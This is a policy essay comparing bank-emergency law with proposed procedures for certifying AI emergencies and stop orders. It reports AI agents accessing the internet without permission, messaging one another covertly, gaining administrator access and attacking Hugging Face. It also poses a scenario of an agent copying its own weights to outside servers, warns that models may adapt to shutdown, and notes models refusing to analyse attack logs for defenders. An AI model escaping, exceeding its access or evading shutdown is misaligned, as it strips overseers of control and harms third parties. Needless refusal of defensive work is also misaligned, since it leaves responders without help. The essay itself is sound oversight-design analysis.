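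Neither dispute is over. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Krumins (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take it, because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal Lin's decision. Unless a higher court changes either ruling, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own supply chain, but the government may not enforce the wider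 ban on agencies and contractors.

### Before the order, within a day, or months later

Anthropic filed its petition in the D.C. Circuit on March 9 (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*), ten days before it received the full determination on March 19, according to its brief (Anthropic, 2026). In April the court refused to suspend the designation but agreed to expedite the case (Washington Examiner, 2026, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*). It ruled 200 days after the petition. Judge Lin acted faster, provisionally blocking the government's actions on March 26, 17 days after Anthropic sued.

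| Timing of review | Example | What it protects best | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the order | Notice and a written reply | The target, against a factual mistake | The danger continues in the meantime |
| Within 24 hours | Orderly liquidation | The target, against an order that plainly fails the legal conditions | No time to test a technical prediction |
| Petition within 60 days | Section 4713; the AI Kill Switch Act | The meaning of the law, and later targets | The order may do its damage first |

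The 60-day deadline is for filing suit, and a ruling may take many months more. The June order against Anthropic lasted 18 days, so a court on that timetable would have ruled long after it ended. Late review still has value because the judge can use internal documents to compare the official reasons with what officials were doing at the time. Lin needed time to make that comparison before finding a pretext.

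A judge with one day could have caught other faults in the Pentagon's case, because the file showed that the wrong office had written the risk assessment and that nobody had discussed alternatives. Procedural conditions like these are the quickest to check, which is a reason to put them in an emergency statute. If the judge in a liquidation case runs out of time, the government wins by default. Congress could instead make an AI order lapse when the court misses its deadline, which would protect the developer better but could put a dangerous model back in use.

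Notice before the order would have prevented the Pentagon's basic error. Michael believed that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation, a misunderstanding that Lin thought the company "could have readily dispelled." She applied a rule from earlier D.C. Circuit cases that requires officials, unless the matter is urgent, to show a company the unclassified evidence and let it answer in writing before they label it a security risk. The exception covers cases where a warning would defeat the purpose, such as freezing a suspected terrorist group's money. It would also cover an AI developer whose model is helping with an attack in progress, but a developer whose model has a newly discovered flaw might well have a few hours to reply.

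During the Second World War, Congress set up a specialized court, the Emergency Court of Appeals, to hear businesses' challenges to price controls. *Baylin Duryea on Judicial Review of Wartime Price Control* (Legal History Blog, 2025) describes a study of this system by Catherine Baylin Duryea. The court could annul a control but could not suspend one while a case was pending, so a challenged control stayed in force unless the government lost.

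The remedy can also depend on what the agency did wrong. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had labeled Hesai, a technology company, a "Chinese military company" without proper procedure. It sent the decision back for correction and left the label in place. Lin struck down Anthropic's designation because its faults went beyond procedure. A court could apply the same distinction to an AI model, keeping a dangerous system offline while officials corrected a defective notice but allowing a safe one back online at once if the finding itself was wrong.

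## Moral hazard and charging the industry for the cost

Even if a court annuls a certification, people will remember that officials protected depositors who had no legal right to protection. Those who expect the same treatment next time have less reason to be careful. Congress requires the FDIC to charge banks for the cost of a systemic risk exception, which spares taxpayers but does little to make anyone more careful. A stop order against an AI model, by contrast, hurts the company that built the model, which gives the company a reason not to look for danger.

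### How a rescue changes behavior

Suppose a business keeps $10 million at one bank, $9.75 million of it uninsured. The bank has a 2 percent chance of failing each year, and if it fails, uninsured depositors would lose a tenth of their money. The expected loss is $19,500 a year, or 0.2 percent of the uninsured amount. The business might respond by asking for more interest, moving its money or paying an accountant to study the bank. If it comes to expect officials to protect it in four failures out of five, the expected loss falls to $3,900 a year, and studying the bank is hardly worth the trouble.

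If all the bank's uninsured depositors think this way, they will accept about 0.16 percentage points less interest for the same risk. That saves a bank with $25 billion of uninsured deposits $40 million a year. The bank's managers can also take more risk without losing customers. The shareholders keep the profit if the risk pays off, but they lose only what they invested if it doesn't, and the insurance fund bears much of the remaining loss.

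For its 2025 review of the Silicon Valley Bank and Signature decisions, GAO examined 18 studies and interviewed four academics. It found general agreement that protecting all deposits can prevent immediate damage but encourages banks to take risks and makes depositors less careful in choosing and watching their bank. The studies dated from 2013 to 2023, so they mostly give reason to expect moral hazard from the March 2023 decision rather than measure it. The Congressional Research Service adds that few people had previously considered either bank too big to fail, so the decision may have widened the group of banks whose depositors expect protection.

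### Evidence from past rescues

Moral hazard is hard to measure because officials rescue troubled banks, which would look risky even if they did not expect a rescue. Dam and Koetter (2012), in *Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard*, dealt with this by using regional politics in Germany, which affected a bank's chance of a rescue but not its risk directly. In their data, which covered 1995 to 2006, a large increase in the expectation of a rescue (two standard deviations) raised a bank's probability of serious distress from 6.6 to 9.4 percent.

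*Safer Ratios, Riskier Portfolios* (Duchin and Sosyura, 2014) studied American banks that applied for capital under the Treasury's 2008 rescue plan. Banks that won approval went on to make riskier loans and buy riskier securities than applicants that did not. They mostly did this within categories that the capital rules treated alike, so their capital ratios improved while their risk of default rose. But these banks stayed open and their shareholders kept their stakes. Since 2010, the FDIC's systemic-risk exception has applied only to failed banks, so it should give managers less reason to take risks.

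The evidence on whether large banks borrow more cheaply is mixed. In 2014 GAO used 42 statistical models to compare the interest that large and small banking companies paid on their bonds. In all 42, the large companies paid less in 2008 and 2009. In more than half, they paid more for 2011 through 2013, at the average level of credit risk. Investors may have believed that the 2010 reforms had ended rescues, or they may have valued a rescue less in calm years. GAO found some support for the second explanation, because most of the models predicted that large companies would again pay less if credit risk rose to its 2008 level.

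*How Important Is Moral Hazard for Distressed Banks?* (Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz, 2020), one of the works that GAO reviewed in 2025, found that distressed banks generally slowed their growth, cut dividends and raised new capital during two periods of crisis, 1985 to 1994 and 2005 to 2014. This is evidence against the idea that managers of failing banks bet everything on a recovery, but it does not show whether banks take too much risk in good years.

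### What depositors did in March 2023

If uninsured depositors watch their banks, they should leave weak ones first, and there is some evidence that they did in March 2023. *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026) cites Cipriani and colleagues (2024), who used payment records to identify 22 banks that had runs that month. A few large depositors accounted for most of the withdrawals, and the banks they left tended to have weak balance sheets.

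But this discipline came very late. Silicon Valley Bank's bond losses had been large for months before its customers ran. Many of those customers may have chosen the bank for convenience. *Hedging Deposit Run Risk Prior to the 2023 Regional Banking Crisis* (2025) cites a finding by Benmelech, Yang and Zator that banks that relied on digital services and had few branches for their size attracted large deposits between 2016 and 2022, then lost large amounts in the 2023 crisis. Depositors who notice a problem only when others are leaving do little to restrain a bank's managers beforehand. The March decision therefore weakened discipline that was already working poorly.

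The exception could also have pushed large depositors toward the biggest banks. The Congressional Research Service points out that small banks will be at a disadvantage if these depositors expect officials to protect deposits only at large banks. GAO found that the 25 largest banks gained deposits in the week of the failures, but the gain was smaller than the outflow from other banks and did not last. Smaller banks' deposits rose steadily from May to December. This is evidence against a lasting flight to the biggest banks, but it doesn't show whether depositors had come to trust their smaller banks or expected officials to protect them there too.

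An expectation of protection can also keep a weak bank in business. *Bank Failures: The Roles of Solvency and Liquidity* (2026), a research review, cites evidence from Martin, Puri and Ufier that insured deposits tend to flow into failing banks and replace the uninsured money that is leaving. If uninsured depositors also felt safe, a failing bank could keep raising money even longer, and its losses could grow.

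### The case for protecting depositors anyway

Defenders of the 2023 decision reply that a banking crisis can cost far more than the protection does. Their argument is strong when the danger is real, because a spreading run does damage immediately while moral hazard builds up slowly. Regulators may also be able to limit moral hazard later, for example by raising capital requirements.

The historical evidence for this reply is weaker than its defenders might expect. The 2026 review concludes that strong banks can usually survive an unwarranted run even without government help. Other banks may lend to them, loyal depositors may stay, and they can demonstrate their strength. At worst, a bank can suspend withdrawals for a time. In March 2023, however, many banks had large bond losses, so it was not obvious which were strong. A suspension also hurts a company that cannot pay its staff for two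 weeks, even if its bank eventually reopens.

The other common reply is that officials did not rescue the people who ran or owned the failed banks. Stempel (2026) reports in *FDIC defeats $1.71 billion claim over Silicon Valley Bank collapse* that the FDIC is suing 17 of the bank's former executives and directors for billions of dollars, alleging gross negligence. Bondholders got no protection either, so the Congressional Research Service reasons that bondholders at other banks still have an incentive to watch for risk.

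This answers the complaint about managers better than the one about depositors. A start-up choosing where to keep its cash has no reason to care that the last bank's shareholders lost everything if its own money would be safe. Careless depositors also make it easier for the next bank's managers, who may not expect to fail, to take risks.

In August 2023 the regulators proposed requiring large banks to issue a minimum amount of long-term debt. GAO explains that holders of this debt cannot withdraw their money quickly, so they have a reason to monitor the bank, and their investment can absorb losses if the bank fails. Long-term debt could therefore restore some discipline without creating a risk of runs. The requirement would also raise funding costs, which would burden smaller banks more.

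### The special assessment

The two failures cost the insurance fund an estimated $19.0 billion, according to the FDIC's *Annual Report 2025*. The law requires the FDIC to recover the part caused by protecting uninsured depositors, which it estimated at $16.7 billion as of September 30, 2025. That estimate was $16.3 billion when the FDIC adopted the charge, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC issues final special assessment to recover Deposit Insurance Fund losses* (2023), and the FDIC later raised it to $19.2 billion. The estimate changes as the FDIC sells the failed banks' assets and settles claims against them, and it will not be final until the FDIC closes the receiverships.

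The law requires the FDIC to consider who benefited from the rescue. The agency based the charge on uninsured deposits because banks with many of them had the most to lose from a spreading run. It used the amounts banks reported for December 31, 2022, and excluded the first $5 billion at each banking organization. According to the FDIC's *Special Assessment Collection* (2025), 114 organizations owed the charge at first, and mergers had reduced the number to 110 by September 2025. The country had 4,388 insured banks at that point, and the great majority paid nothing.

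The rate was initially 3.36 basis points a quarter for eight quarters (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point). By late 2025 the FDIC expected a full eighth payment to bring in about $250 million too much, so in December it cut the rate for that payment, due March 30, 2026, to 2.97 basis points.

A bank with $25 billion of uninsured deposits pays on $20 billion:

| Collection | Quarterly rate | Charge per quarter | Total |
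| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First seven quarters | 0.0336% | $6.72 million | $47.04 million |
| Eighth quarter | 0.0297% | $5.94 million | $5.94 million |
| All eight | | | $52.98 million |

A bank with $5 billion of uninsured deposits pays nothing, and one with $6 billion pays about $2.6 million.

The December rule also provides for refunds, as credits against banks' regular insurance premiums. The largest unresolved item was a claim by Silicon Valley Bank's former parent for $1.71 billion it had deposited at the bank. The FDIC had counted the whole amount as a loss. ABA Banking Journal's *ABA urges FDIC to pause special assessment collection* (2026) reports that the American Bankers Association asked the FDIC to postpone the last collection until the courts had decided. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, had called the original 2023 rule flawed and supported the changes.

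In late August 2026 Beth Labson Freeman, a federal judge in California, ruled that the parent could not pursue the claim. Stempel reports that she found the parent's officers negligent in taking excessive risks with the bank's money and held the parent responsible. The next month a federal appeals court in New York held that the FDIC did not need to file a claim in the parent's bankruptcy to keep its right to set the parent's debts against the deposit, according to Law360's *2nd Circ. Says FDIC Need Not File Claim To Save SVB Setoff*.

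Banks will get a credit only after a final judgment or settlement, and only if the FDIC has by then collected more than its estimated losses. If the full $1.71 billion were deducted from the total charge and nothing else changed, the bank in the example would get back $5.4 million, about a tenth of what it paid. If the final losses exceed the amount collected, the FDIC will charge banks once more, with 45 days' notice.

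### Does a later charge deter anyone?

The banks that caused the loss no longer exist, so the special assessment falls on the surviving banks. Two surviving banks with the same uninsured deposits pay the same amount, even if one managed its risks well and the other nearly failed. The FDIC based the charge on deposits from a date before the crisis, so banks could not escape it by moving deposits afterwards, but they also could not reduce it by becoming safer.

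The prospect of a similar charge after the next crisis gives a bank little reason to rely less on uninsured deposits. The FDIC has levied one such assessment in the 35 years since Congress created the exception, so the $52.98 million charge averages about $1.5 million a year. Even if the charge came every ten years, it would average $5.3 million a year, far less than the $40 million that the same bank would save in the earlier example if its depositors expected protection.

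In theory, banks that expect to pay for one another's failures have a reason to press for stricter supervision. But when 110 organizations share the bill, each gains little from its own effort, and a bank cannot inspect a competitor's books. The assessment therefore protects taxpayers much better than it prevents future failures.

Charging banks in advance would deter risk-taking more than charging them afterward. The Congressional Research Service points out that if insurance had covered all deposits from the start, Silicon Valley Bank and Signature would have paid toward the cost. The FDIC's regular premiums also rise with a bank's risk, while the special assessment does not. But full insurance in advance would guarantee depositors protection they can now only hope for, leaving them no reason to watch their bank. In its 2023 review of deposit insurance, the FDIC therefore preferred higher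 limits only for business payment accounts, where a loss does the most immediate harm. GAO notes that banks and depositors might disguise other accounts as payment accounts.

Collecting later also avoids imposing a large bill during a crisis, which could weaken the banks that officials are trying to save. For this reason, the FDIC waited until June 2024 for the first payment and spread the rest over two years. In June 2026 it proposed lower regular premiums, citing the fund's financial health (Sanneh, 2026, *FDIC proposes slim resolution plans, lower insurance fees*). Lower premiums would make the system depend somewhat more on charging banks after a failure.

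### Stop orders and the reason not to look

A stop order takes away a developer's product, so it is unlikely to make developers careless the way deposit guarantees make depositors careless. If anything, the threat of losing a model should encourage a developer to build it safely. But the threat could also lead the developer to avoid producing evidence that officials would use against it.

Suppose a model has a flaw that would help someone carry out a serious cyberattack, and the developer could find it with a cheap test. The model earns $20 million a day. If the developer finds and reports the flaw, officials suspend the model for 18 days, the length of the June 2026 order against Anthropic, and the developer loses $360 million. If the developer doesn't test, it faces a 10 percent chance of an attack that would require it to pay $1 billion, an expected cost of $100 million. Financially, the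 developer is better off by $260 million if it doesn't test. But if the attack would do $10 billion of damage, the public's expected loss without the test is $1 billion, so the public would much prefer that the developer test.

In this example, testing and reporting would be cheaper than staying ignorant if the order lasted less than five days, or if the expected penalty for staying ignorant were more than $260 million. The FRONTIER Act's highest penalty is $10 million per violation per day, so a single violation would have to last 26 days to cost that much, even if the developer were certain to be caught. A shorter or narrower order for companies that report their own problems may therefore work better than a larger fine.

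A developer can look less hard for problems without breaking any rule. It can test fewer capabilities, give its testers less time, or keep outside evaluators away from its newest models. Banks have done something similar under the threat of supervision. Silicon Valley Bank, for example, failed its own tests and changed the assumptions. The June order followed research by Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, and another investor might now hesitate to search for flaws in a product it profits from.

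The two AI bills would reduce this problem in different ways. The AI Kill Switch Act excludes structured testing, so a developer could run a dangerous experiment without giving officials grounds for an order, but the exclusion would also rule out some of the clearest early warnings as grounds. The FRONTIER Act would make honesty less risky for the developer by normally letting it fix a problem first. The Act's outside inspectors would have their own duty to report, though the developer would choose and pay them.

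American aviation uses a more direct method. Pilots who promptly report an accidental violation to a program run by NASA can generally avoid a penalty, which has helped officials learn about hazards before those hazards cause a crash. An AI law could work the same way. Officials would still restrict a dangerous model, but they would not fine the company for what it had disclosed.

A developer's rivals could win customers while its model is offline, so they may look for flaws that the developer would prefer not to find. They would also gain from exaggerating those flaws, so officials would need to repeat the rivals' tests.

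### When the public might pay for AI failures

AI companies could create the same kind of moral hazard as banks if investors expected the government to rescue them from failure. If hospitals, banks and public agencies depended on one developer's models, its bankruptcy could suddenly interrupt their work, and officials would feel strong pressure to prevent it. Lenders who expected a rescue would charge the company less interest, and it could borrow to expand with less concern about whether revenue from customers would ever cover the cost.

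The ban on Federal Reserve programs to save a single firm makes it difficult to rescue an AI developer. But a large developer with a good credit rating could benefit from market-wide bond purchases like those of 2020, and Congress could fund a rescue itself.

A bridge bank is a useful precedent because it keeps a service running while the owners lose their investment. Treating an AI company the same way would give its shareholders no reason to welcome a rescue. But its customers would be in the position of uninsured depositors. If they expected the government to keep the service running, they would have less reason to pay for a backup.

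The public may also end up paying for the damage that a model causes, even if nobody has promised that it will. A company worth $50 billion that causes $500 billion of damage can pay at most about a tenth of it, and victims or taxpayers bear the rest. The shareholders lose no more than they would in a $50 billion disaster, so they have too little reason to spend money on preventing the larger one.

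### Levies, insurance and liability

An AI emergency creates several kinds of cost. Officials have to investigate and test the model, its users may lose business while it is offline, and the model may already have injured people or damaged property. The main ways to pay differ in how quickly they produce money and in whose behavior they affect:

| Method | Who pays | When the money arrives | Effect on care | Main weakness |
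| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Levy in advance | All large developers | Before an emergency | Modest, if the rate rises with risk | Nobody can yet measure the risk well |
| Levy afterwards | Surviving developers | Months or years later | Very small | Few companies to share the bill |
| Compulsory insurance | Insurers, out of premiums | After a claim, up to a limit | Good, if insurers inspect and price the risk | Little past data on losses |
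| Liability | The developer at fault | After a lawsuit | Strong, up to what the company can pay | Proof is difficult, and records become evidence |

A levy modeled on the FDIC's would be hard to apply after an AI emergency. The FDIC's $16.7 billion bill averaged about $150 million for each of the 110 banking organizations. If five large AI developers split the same bill equally, each would owe $3.3 billion, and if the one responsible had gone bankrupt, the other four would owe $4.2 billion each. AI also has no obvious equivalent of uninsured deposits, which the FDIC used to divide the bill. Revenue is easy to measure and reflects what a company can afford, but it doesn't show how careful the company is.

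The Price-Anderson Act, which governs nuclear accidents in the United States, combines insurance with a later levy. The operator of each large reactor buys $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the industry pays up to about $158 million for every reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Congress decides what to do about any damage beyond that. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. The threat of new regulation was probably a stronger motive than the levy, but companies can evidently watch one another when a single failure threatens them all. Critics of the act object that capping what operators owe is itself a subsidy. An AI company's limited assets create the same problem, because they also cap what it can pay.

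Liability puts the cost on the company that caused the harm, so in principle it deters best, but it works less well for disasters too large for any company to pay for. Weil (2024) proposes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that courts award punitive damages when a model does limited harm that could easily have been much worse. The company would then pay for the catastrophic risk while it still had the money. Courts would have to estimate how likely the catastrophe had been, which is the same judgment that makes AI emergencies hard to certify. Such awards could also discourage developers from writing down what they know.

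An annual levy on large developers is the simplest way to fund officials' own testing, because the cost is predictable and officials need the staff before an emergency begins. The levy should not depend on how many problems a developer reports, since that would give the developer another reason not to look for them. Liability backed by compulsory insurance is a suitable way to pay for damage that a model causes, and an industry levy could cover part of what the responsible company and its insurer cannot pay.

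## A certification procedure for AI emergencies built from these parts

Officials have to decide that an AI emergency exists before a levy or an insurance policy can help pay for it. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) complained in October that lawmakers want AI kill switches but have left it "dangerously unclear" who would use them, what they would shut off and when. Financial law has rules that settle similar questions for banks, and Congress could combine eight of them into a procedure for AI. The procedure described here is a draft for testing, not a bill or an established proposal, and its deadlines are guesses.

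### Eight steps and the rules they copy

| Step | Deadline | Financial rule it copies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Government examiners work inside each large developer | Always in place | Resident examiners at the largest banks |
| 2. A technical body recommends an order in writing | Hour 6 | The FDIC board's recommendation under the systemic risk exception |
| 3. A second body, with its own evidence, agrees | Hour 6 | The Federal Reserve Board's separate vote under the same exception |
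| 4. One cabinet member decides and signs | Hour 6 | The Treasury Secretary's finding |
| 5. The order uses only actions on a fixed list | Set in advance | The 2010 limits on the form of emergency help |
| 6. A judge reviews the order in a sealed case | 24 hours after filing | Orderly liquidation |
| 7. The cabinet member reports to Congress | 7 days | Section 13(3) lending |
| 8. GAO audits the decision | 60 days, and again 180 days later | The 2026 amendment to the systemic risk exception |

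An order would require a listed event, such as a model escaping its developer's control. It would also require a finding that the danger is serious and immediate and that the order would reduce it.

The examiners would have a legal right to see logs and question staff, whereas today's evaluators work inside developers by consent. ARI proposes such a team, modeled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks, whose members would have to report an imminent danger immediately. Examiners would also need plans on file, as bank examiners do. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a registry in which developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and agencies record in advance how they would respond to given scenarios. Such a plan could name the person who can disconnect a server at night and the hospitals that cannot lose the service.

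The obvious technical body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing center. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) examines the responses to the 2007–08 financial crisis, a ransomware attack and COVID-19. It concludes that crisis governance works best when it draws on existing institutions, and it calls for AI safety institutes to have formal crisis mandates. According to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations and has testing agreements with five developers. But it has only about 30 staff. Keeping three people on duty around the clock would take about 13 employees working 40 hours a week, more than two-fifths of the center. Having specialists on call at home would be cheaper, but they would be slower to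 respond.

The Commerce Secretary can dismiss CAISI's leaders, so someone else should decide whether to certify an emergency. If the Secretary of Homeland Security decides, CAISI's recommendation comes from outside the decider's own department, as the FDIC's and the Federal Reserve's recommendations come from outside the Treasury.

The second body could be a five-member board that could act with three votes, with technical staff on loan from the National Security Agency. It would collect its evidence from cloud companies, internet providers and the victims of attacks rather than from the developer. A President could probably dismiss its members, so the board would mainly protect against honest mistakes.

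Some emergencies cannot wait six hours. The Secretary could therefore order a 24-hour hold on the technical body's spoken advice, after finding in writing that the matter is too urgent for the second body to vote first. This copies the rule that lets as few as two Federal Reserve governors approve a loan when they cannot reach their colleagues. A hold could only cut a model's connections to the outside world, isolate a server where officials have found a copy, and preserve evidence. A full order could use anything on the list:

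- Stop the developer from running the model, or switch off one of its capabilities.
- Limit access to approved users, or move users to an earlier version.
- Require cloud companies to find and isolate copies of the model.
- Preserve the weights and the logs.

Officials could not demand shares in the company, as they did with AIG, or exclude it from unrelated government contracts. The list includes mild measures because most problems don't justify a shutdown. Rasser suggests a patch and monitoring would be enough for a narrow jailbreak. Maldonado (2026) points out in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* that the June dispute ended with Mythos 5 going back to roughly 100 vetted institutions, which shows that a narrower remedy had been available.

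The judge would check that the listed event happened, that both bodies agreed and that the order stays within the list. As in a bank liquidation, the judge would not decide how bad the danger is. If the court missed its deadline, the order would continue for 48 hours and then lapse. An order the judge upheld would last 14 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with new findings and both bodies' agreement.

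### A model on outside servers

Suppose that at 6 p.m. on a Friday a developer reports that one of its models, working as a research agent inside the company, has copied its own weights to a rented server at an American cloud company. Hospitals and businesses use the same model. The developer doesn't yet know that the agent has made a second copy at another American cloud company and a third at a host abroad. Three governments with different laws receive the same call:

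| | Letter from one official, as in June 2026 | AI Kill Switch Act | Assembled procedure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hour 1 | The Commerce Secretary knows what the developer has told him and sends a letter | The Homeland Security Secretary has the developer's report and is calling the two officials he must consult | An examiner has confirmed from the logs that the weights left; the Secretary orders a hold, and the first cloud company isolates its copy |
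| Hour 6 | The model is off for all users; only Commerce and the developer know why | The Secretary has found a loss of control and ordered the model off; the developer is warning users | The second body has learned of the second copy from a cloud company; both bodies agree, and the Secretary signs an order and files it in court |
| Hour 24 | The developer has found the second copy; Commerce knows only what the developer passes on | Auditors are checking that the developer has complied | Both American copies are offline; officials have traced the third and are asking a foreign government for help |
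| Hour 72 | No outsider has reviewed the letter, and it has no end date | The developer may be waiting for an answer to its appeal; Congress has no date for a report | The judge has upheld the order, which has 11 days left; Congress will have a report by the end of Friday |

The letter first shuts down the developer's own service, but the danger is not in that service. The letter also fits the case badly because a license requirement restricts a company from sending its model abroad, and here the company isn't sending it, even though copying weights to a foreign server looks more like an export than anything Anthropic's users did in June.

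The Kill Switch Act fits much better, since the U.S. House text counts a model's unauthorized access to its own weights as a loss of control. The Secretary could order the developer to act. He could subpoena the cloud companies' records but could not order them to act. If the copying began during a structured test, the developer could argue that no covered incident had occurred.

The assembled procedure does best against the American copies because its list of actions includes orders to cloud companies. Congress could add that power to the Kill Switch Act without requiring more signatures. Cloud companies would probably also help a developer who called them, even if the law didn't require it, so the designs differ less in practice than in the table. None of the three designs can compel the foreign host.

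Waiting for the second body takes five hours longer than acting on the hold alone. If the number of copies doubles every six hours, it grows about 1.8-fold between hour 1 and hour 6. If a developer waits two days to report, such as over a weekend, it grows 256-fold. On these figures, late reporting does far more damage than waiting for a second opinion. Real growth would probably be slower, because each copy needs expensive chips, and sending a one-terabyte file over a gigabit connection takes more than two hours.

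Real developers may take much longer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May one internal team noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a security incident on July 5 did not know that the agents were also passing messages to one another. Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems on July 11. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. OpenAI connected the attack to its own models only on July 20, so the six-hour clock would have started nine days after the break-in.

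The best argument for collecting evidence from two places is that OpenAI had the agents' logs and Hugging Face had the traces of the attack, and for several days nobody compared them. An examiner at OpenAI and a second body in touch with Hugging Face could have done so by July 16, if the examiner had heard about the internet access and thought it important.

Legal deadlines would not always have forced an earlier warning. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026), the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. The Kill Switch Act allows 15 days after the developer becomes aware of an incident. The certification procedure would need to require companies to report a listed event within hours, and even that requirement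 would have no effect until someone at the company recognized what had happened.

### The same report, by mistake

Now suppose the agent did nothing wrong. A contractor rented storage to back up the weights and forgot to register it. The backup ran under the agent's credentials, so the monitoring software attributed it to the agent. The developer reaches the contractor at 2 p.m. on Saturday, 20 hours after reporting.

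| | Letter from one official | AI Kill Switch Act | Assembled procedure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hour 1 | The Secretary believes the report and sends a letter | The Secretary believes the report and is consulting | The examiner sees a transfer under the agent's credentials; the Secretary orders a hold |
| Hour 6 | The model is off for all users | The model is off for all users | The cloud company says a person opened the account and nothing is running on it; the second body refuses, and the hold ends |
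| Hour 24 | Commerce has the contractor's explanation but no duty to respond | The Secretary has the explanation and until Thursday to answer the developer's appeal | The model has been running normally since midnight |
| Hour 72 | Off, unless the Secretary has withdrawn the letter | Off, unless the Secretary has lifted the order | Congress will have a report on the hold by Friday |

A sensible Secretary would restore the model on Saturday under any of these laws, but they differ in what happens if the Secretary is slow, embarrassed or hostile. If the model earns $20 million a day, the loss under the Kill Switch Act would be about $112 million by Thursday afternoon, when the Secretary's silence would count as a refusal. The hold affects only the features that connect to outside systems, so if those bring in a quarter of the revenue, five hours without them would cost about $1 million.

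The report to Congress is due even though the Secretary never signed a full order. If only a full order triggered the report, officials could rely on repeated holds and leave no record.

These facts favor the assembled procedure because one call to a cloud company settles the question. In a worse case, the copy is running on a small host that nobody thinks to ask. The second body finds nothing and refuses approval, and the hold ends while the copy keeps running. Congress could reduce this risk by letting every hold for a suspected escape run its full 24 hours. That would raise the cost of the false alarm to about $5 million, which seems worth paying to guard against a real escape.

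Judging a disputed jailbreak requires other evidence. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes a cybersecurity researcher who reviewed the June findings and said that the people behind them were "asking questions normal defenders would ask AI." The second body could not have checked that opinion against cloud records, so it would need its own testers to repeat the demonstration on other models. Rasser thinks officials could check a specific claim of this kind in 72 hours if they already had the model's pre-release test results. He would then allow 30 days for a full written determination. For a technical dispute, his timetable is more realistic than six hours, and mild restrictions could apply in the meantime.

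### Where AI differs from banking

Bank regulators have closed thousands of banks, most of them small, and have learned from their mistakes. They have much less experience with emergencies, since Treasury Secretaries have made only five systemic-risk findings. AI officials have almost no cases of either kind to learn from. Mengesha argues that they cannot safely learn by repeated trial, because the harm could be severe and there could be little time to respond.

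They also lack agreed categories. Mengesha gives the example of a model that escapes but fails to improve itself, leaving officials unsure how dangerous it is. With a list of events, they can act on the escape without answering that question, but they still have to choose between isolating one server and closing a service. China's 2025 guidelines for generative AI services go some way toward a common scale. Zhang and colleagues report that the guidelines sort security incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, although many of these incidents are far from catastrophic.

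The biggest difference is the remedy. In a bank run, the remedy is a promise to pay, which usually works after a single announcement and may cost very little if it turns out to have been unnecessary. A stop order does harm from the first minute, so it can do more damage than a guarantee if the alarm is false. It also works only on the copies of the AI that somebody finds, so it can help less than a guarantee in a real emergency.

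A model may also anticipate attempts to shut it down and adapt to them, as Danielsson (2025) warns in *AI and financial stability*. In July OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. If officials sent a sealed order to a developer's ordinary email system, the model might be able to read it. They would need telephones, and computers that the model has never been able to reach.

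### Models that no order can reach

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable computers can run the model, and nobody can recall it. Maldonado concludes that officials should evaluate such models before publication, and that foreign models may call for sanctions or other international measures. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reports that the UK government rejected calls for an AI kill switch in September. A British switch would have had limited reach because most leading models run on American companies' systems. An American switch would be similarly limited against models run in China.

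The availability of equivalent models should affect the decision to stop a domestic one. Maldonado wants officials to show first that open-weight and foreign systems don't already offer the same capability. If they do, stopping the domestic model sends users to models that the US government can neither monitor nor switch off. This condition makes sense for a jailbreak, but less so for an escape, where the danger comes from what one particular model is doing, even if its rivals are equally capable.

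Stopping a model can also disrupt the work of people who depend on it. British lawmakers noted that hospitals were using Fable 5 when it went offline in June, according to Maldonado. Danielsson similarly argues that officials can suspend trading, but financial institutions that need AI to function cannot simply turn it off, and a shutdown might cause more disruption than it prevents. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) describes emergency shutdown systems as standard equipment at refineries and chemical plants. Engineers design those plants to be safe when stopped, but not every hospital that uses a model is set up to run safely without it.

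Some of the people responding to an emergency will need AI themselves. When Hugging Face tried to analyze the July attack, Fable 5 and an older Anthropic model refused to read logs full of real attack commands, Tom's Hardware reports. Its staff turned to GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. An order that cut off all access to an American model could put responders in the same position, so the list of actions should let officials preserve access for approved defenders.

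### The case against borrowing from finance

A critic could accept all these repairs and still say that finance is the wrong model. Financial certifications mostly let officials provide a benefit, so banks and depositors cooperate. This is partly why three institutions could agree in one afternoon in 2023. A stop order takes a product away from a company that holds most of the evidence and will dispute the facts. Grounding an aircraft type is a closer match, because it withdraws a dangerous product from people who want to keep using it. Mengesha looks to nuclear safety, pandemic preparedness and cybersecurity, which have common incident scales and duties to warn others.

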